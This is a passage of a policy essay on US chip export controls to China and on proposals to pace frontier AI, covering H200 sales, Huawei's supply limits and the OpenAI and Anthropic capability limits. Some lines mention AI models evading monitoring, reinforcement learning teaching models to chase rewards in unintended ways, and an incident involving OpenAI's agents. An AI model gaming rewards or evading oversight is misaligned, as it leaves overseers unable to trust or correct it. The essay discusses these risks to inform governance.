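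- **August 2026.** The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- **November 2026.** About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

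Chinese companies wanted far more. By January they had ordered over two million H200s at about $27,000 each, worth

2 million × $27,000 = $54 billion,

which is close to Huang's figure for the whole market. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so those orders alone exceeded the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates were inside China at the end of 2025. Beijing was willing to forgo a great deal of computing power.

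Beijing's most likely reason is to protect Chinese chipmakers. Officials see American chips as a stopgap until domestic manufacturers catch up, according to The Decoder's account of reporting by The Information. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought in January that Beijing was also holding out for larger concessions on US technology controls. The limited approvals in July are consistent with both motives.

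Beijing's protection has a large gap, though. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. At list price, those orders exceed $35 billion, about three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. If Nvidia delivers the cards and Chinese customs lets them in, Huawei's biggest customers will be spending heavily on American hardware.

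Beijing's refusals weaken the argument for selling chips to China, because Washington can't reopen the Chinese market alone. But Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Chinese companies a reason to keep a domestic supplier even when Nvidia's chips are available. The controls may therefore still have sped up China's chip industry in a way that lifting them can't undo.

### Customers, money and engineering

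The most direct test would compare China's spending on chips before and after October 2022, but no comparable public totals exist, so market share is the next best measure. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites.

That is a big change, but part of it comes from Nvidia selling less, because both governments blocked H20 sales for part of 2025.

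Huawei did make more chips, but its rising prices in 2026 suggest that customers already wanted more than it could supply. If so, another lost Nvidia sale mostly raises Huawei's prices. Higher prices bring in money for research and new factories, which should help output later, but SMIC cannot buy an extreme ultraviolet machine however much money comes in. Huawei also has few chips to spare for foreign customers, so Huang's warning about Chinese strength abroad applies more to the next decade than to this one.

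Chinese buyers like Tencent could also afford more good AI chips if Chinese factories could make them. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

The engineering part of Huang's argument has better evidence. After failing to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, DeepSeek worked with Huawei on the software, and it now serves customers on the Ascend 950DT using code it has published. A developer with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had much less reason to do this. The software also helps every other Ascend customer, and distributing it doesn't require scarce memory. Zhang Yi, who founded the Chinese research firm iiMedia, predicted in The Straits Times that the switch to domestic chips will become "irreversible"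 once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

Tencent and Alibaba described both a benefit and a drawback of US chip controls when they reported results in the week of the November rule on remote access. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the controls would "speed up" China's chip industry and that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He also said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Running finished models was less of a concern, because a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do it.

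Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that domestic computing power was developing faster than the company had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He told analysts that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he expects their production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, from 53 percent for AI and cloud in the latest quarter.

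Both companies had reasons to sound confident because shares in Chinese cloud providers had just fallen and Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong. That makes their admissions of slower training and slower growth more credible. What they said fits Chan's prediction of a near-term delay followed by a stronger domestic industry.

### Finished chips, machines and memory

The incentive argument applies differently to each kind of control. A ban on finished chips removes a product that competes with Huawei's, while a ban on chipmaking machines or HBM deprives Huawei and SMIC of equipment and parts they need to compete.

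Controls on machines and memory also create protected markets, but for different companies. Chinese toolmakers gain customers when a foundry can't buy from ASML, and CXMT gains them when Huawei can't buy HBM from South Korea. CXMT's rapid expansion of HBM production is probably the clearest case of a control stimulating the industry it restricts, though the expansion hasn't yet ended Huawei's HBM shortage.

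Chipmaking machines take longer to replace. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan add 89 percent of the value in this equipment, according to industry figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, so China has few foreign alternatives when all three cooperate. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports through a joint committee. Those controls delayed their adversaries but didn't stop them from eventually getting the technology, and the think tank expects the same for China.

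Beijing was also protecting its toolmakers on its own initiative. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that companies building chip factories in China must prove that at least half of their equipment is Chinese. Lifting US controls on machines wouldn't remove that requirement, but it would let SMIC buy the best foreign tools for the other half.

The worst combination for the United States would be to withhold chips while supplying chipmaking machines, since Chinese chipmakers would then have both customers and the equipment to supply them. Feith thinks US policy was too close to this in June. China was still buying enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American companies shipping from plants abroad. ASML still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.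 The MATCH Act would tighten equipment controls, though after a late change ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

Many people who disagree about selling chips to China could agree on withholding chipmaking equipment. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told a Senate committee in June that controls on this equipment were crucial to America's technological lead, while his administration was licensing sales of H200 chips. Selling chips and withholding equipment is a consistent policy if the main aim is to keep Huawei small, but it immediately gives Chinese developers much more compute.

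The harm from selling China H200s looks larger than the benefit. Two million of them would have more than doubled the compute inside China. Huawei would have had fewer customers, but it can't make enough chips for the ones it has, and Beijing could still have cut off the sales at any time. The argument for selling gets stronger if Chinese memory and machines improve enough that Huawei is short of customers rather than parts. Even then, selling would work only if Beijing allowed the imports.

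### Does a chip sold to China cost an American developer one?

The assumption so far has been that Nvidia could make extra chips for China. If it is already making as many chips as its suppliers allow, a chip for a Chinese customer uses memory and factory time that could have gone into a chip for someone else.

The loss to other buyers can be larger than the gain to China. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and counts as one H100e. A Blackwell chip contains eight stacks of the same generation and, in the GB200 version, counts as 2.53 H100e. If memory is the limit, the stacks in one H200 could instead have supported

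6 ÷ 8 × 2.53 ≈ 1.9 H100e.

If TSMC's wafer supply is the limit, the figure is about 1.3, because an H200 has one large logic die and a Blackwell has two. Either way, building older chips for China uses scarce parts inefficiently.

Actual sales have been too small to matter much. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That total covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If they were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 90,000. The same memory could have gone into Blackwells totaling about 170,000 H100e, or 3 percent of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter of 2026.

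Filling all the Chinese orders would have been another matter. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in January, so it would have had to make about 1.3 million more. If memory was the limit, that would have cost other customers

1.3 million × 1.9 ≈ 2.5 million H100e,

about 11 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 and more than OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

These calculations assume that other customers would have bought everything Nvidia could make. Nvidia's statements support this for its newest chips. After the November rule on remote access, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops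 Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, another customer is waiting for every new chip that goes to a data centre serving Chinese customers.

It is less clear that American developers wanted more H200s, which are two generations behind. But rental prices for AI chips rose during 2026, and Anthropic paid far above its usual rates for short-term capacity, so customers would probably have used many of the H200s. The 600,000 stored in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and neither Chinese nor American developers can use them while they are in storage.

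### Putting American buyers first

The January rule guards against displacement by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't hurt American supply and by capping shipments at 50 percent.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the certification covers delays to any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider how H200 sales to China would affect American orders for Blackwells. But BIS allows for "normal lead times", and when every customer already waits months, a somewhat longer wait is hard to attribute to those sales. The certification also mentions foundry capacity but not memory, so a memory shortage would count only if it delayed an American order.

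The cap does less to prevent displacement, because it depends on past sales. Nvidia could use its whole allowance in a year when every H200 used memory that American customers needed. The cap fits BIS's other stated purpose for the conditions, which is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

Despite the safeguards, BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee (RadarOnline, *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales*, 2026). Many of these chips may never have reached China. If most of the approved chips were H200s, together they would provide about as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

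In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a stricter approach. His GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia to offer AI chips to American companies before sending them to China. The January rule's certification leaves the exporter to judge whether there is a shortage, subject to checks by BIS, whereas Banks's bill would let American buyers claim chips by placing an order. During a shortage they might buy every chip, so the bill would work much like a ban, but it would have little effect when supply was ample.

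Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the 2025 defence bill. Huang called the act "detrimental" to the United States at the time. In December 2026 he sounded closer to Banks's position, telling senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. When Banks pointed out the contradiction, Huang said he didn't recall the remark and didn't know the details of the act.

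Huang's principle covers only the most advanced chips, so it wouldn't prevent the kind of displacement that H200 sales cause. The same is true of much of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Banks bill that Congress is about to vote on. The bill would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, but the H200 is a generation older. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November without giving a reason. If shipments resume, the certification and the cap will still be the main protection for American buyers.

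## Does a smaller field make frontier AI easier to govern?

A small number of developers is easier to watch, and in 2026 the developers agreed on broad principles within weeks. By early December, though, they hadn't agreed on any limit that an outsider could check, and none of their proposals bound a Chinese developer.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for using chips to govern AI. Anyone can copy data or a published method, but a chip is a physical object that a government can count and withhold. Frontier models need thousands of chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government can therefore use chips to learn who is building large models, steer computing power towards uses it favours, and cut off developers that break its rules. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could harm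 privacy and centralise power.

This argument depends on there being few chipmakers, and it would still work with many developers. If a hundred developers rented from five cloud companies, those five would have records of all of them. Having few developers also helps, because fewer companies have to be inspected and fewer have to agree.

### What a chip count misses

Counting chips shows who could build a frontier model, but not who is building one. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, a 90-day run of that size needs

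3,700 to 8,700 H100s,

which is less than a twentieth of 1 percent of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The revenue and spending tests would do most of the work, and company accounts are enough to apply those.

Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, and has proposed eventually moving to thresholds based on capability. Capability thresholds are harder to enforce from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

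### Agreeing on a limit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among developers in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him almost immediately.

At the end of the month, the five largest American developers and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to "police yourselves".

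Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and at the first limit this would include showing that people could still monitor what its models do. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and complained that it couldn't tell whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

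The proposal lacks most of what a working agreement needs. It gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity scores with its own code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He doubted that perplexity could serve as the limit, because reinforcement learning makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. Developers usually report perplexity as loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The capability scores come from Anthropic's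 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure or respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He would combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

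This exchange is the best evidence that a small field helps. Twelve days after OpenAI published commercially sensitive data, its closest rival did the same. But a limit based on any measure will restrict some developers more than others, depending on how they train their models, and the two companies disagreed about what to measure even though both say they want limits. Microsoft's AI chief and researchers at Google DeepMind also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

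### The antitrust suit

Agreements among a few large rivals are suspect under competition law, even agreements to be careful. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back product improvements. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that the companies might want such an agreement because a company loses customers if it slows down alone but not if its rivals slow down too. Four days after the suit, though, OpenAI and Anthropic released models cheaper than their predecessors, so they were still competing on price.

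The companies still proposed limits in public after the suit, but the legal risk may have influenced how they did so. Kaplan writes that under OpenAI's plan, developers would "individually" adopt common limits. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published hours before OpenAI's proposal, he asked for legislation. Under his plan, a regulator could block models that lack adequate safeguards, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. If Congress passed such a law, companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves, and any company that refused to cooperate would still have to comply.

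Neither plan covers developers outside the United States. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep approaching today's frontier. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so an American limit wouldn't hold back the most capable AI for long unless others adopted it too.

### Does an American lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic wants to lengthen that gap. Amodei argues that American developers can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so democracies should use chip controls and measures against distillation to keep their lead as large as possible. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

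The lead isn't that long, since Chinese models trailed by four to eight months in the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic's own delay fits easily, since it postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The proposed waiting period is a tighter fit. A developer that built two much stronger models a year would spend

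2 × 60 to 90 days = four to six months

of each year waiting. It could keep working with older models, so its progress would slow by less than that, but the cost would recur every year. The controls could lengthen the lead, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects in the near term. A slower American frontier would also leave Chinese developers less to distil.

Washington also seems unlikely to use a longer lead to be more cautious. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump put the American lead at a year or more and gave it as a reason not to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. She argues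 that fear of China is based on more than model scores, so no measured lead will end it and "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. Amodei could answer that objection by naming a lead at which he would want the United States to slow down, but he asks only for the largest lead possible.

### Do the controls make an agreement harder?

Some critics think pursuing a lead makes China less willing to agree to anything. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to contain Chinese AI and exclude China from setting the rules. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

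The New Indian Express column makes the case with a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each player weighs how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and whether the prize exists. In one outcome the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. According to the column, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. That is a reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing, a step Amodei's essay mentions only briefly. But a laggard with too few chips to overtake the leader during the pause is less of a threat, even if it keeps sprinting.

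The 2026 summits are a partial test. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although most of the chip controls remained in place. The US trade representative said the US had excluded national security controls from the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Washington was therefore not offering to relax the controls in return for an agreement.

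The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access took effect. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would still restrict advanced chips (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's readout mentioned chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

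The controls didn't prevent the two governments from talking about AI safety, even in the week when Washington tightened them with a new rule and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But their agreement was easy to reach, since it required neither side to give up computing power or admit inspectors. Diplomacy also affected the controls. Asked before the trip about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there", and American media reported that he had put off tougher limits.

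### Counting chips made in China

An agreement to limit frontier training would require each side to know roughly what the other was doing. Cold War arms treaties worked best where each side could see the other's weapons from a distance. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from afar.

Legal sales of foreign chips leave records outside China. Nvidia reports its revenue, and US licences can require an exporter to say who will use the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that only about a quarter of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 came from legal sales, while smuggled chips made up another quarter and Chinese-made chips the remaining half. US controls have kept China's total down, but they have also pushed Chinese buyers towards smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which are harder for outsiders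 to count. Washington can't attach reporting conditions to Huawei chips or stop their delivery if China breaks an agreement.

Outsiders could still use satellite images to estimate roughly how much power a data centre uses, as they did for Huawei's site at Horinger. But the images don't show which chips are inside. Nvidia's GB200s provide about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as the chips at Horinger, so a 100-megawatt building could hold between 48,000 and 121,000 H100e, depending on the chips. Analysts' figures for SMIC's advanced wafer output also differ by more than a factor of two.

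China's chip output will probably stay much smaller than Nvidia's for years, but a secret training run would need little of it. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would use 4 to 10 percent of the computing power of the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Counting Chinese-made chips would be fairly simple if Beijing consented, because production depends so heavily on SMIC and CXMT that inspectors at a handful of factories could follow most of it. They would also need access to data centres to find out how the chips were being used. Amodei wants American developers to give evaluators the kind of access an employee has, but neither government has offered the other such access.

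### Who watches the watchers?

The companies that would be easiest to oversee also have the most influence over the people who oversee them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI executives were involved in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. After a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws (UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*).

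Some evaluators have personal or financial ties to the small group of frontier developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, which investigated a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Ordinary companies pay their auditors too, but a contract of that size gives an auditor a strong reason to keep the client happy. A public agency with its own budget and technical staff would be less exposed to that pressure.

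The magazine's main charge is that regulation would protect Anthropic from newcomers. The June framework largely avoids this, because its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The November plan lets regulators set the threshold, so the charge could still prove right. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of companies capturing their regulator, which usually happens slowly and out of public view. He argues that business loses power as an issue becomes politically prominent, and that AI is now very prominent. In September, the heads of four leading developers asked for a slower pace and Trump refused, which supports Tabarrok's argument to some extent.

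A government could also monitor developers through the cloud companies that rent them chips, which would work just as well if there were many developers. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also build competing models. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic too, so the cloud companies would be reporting on their own customers, rivals and investments.
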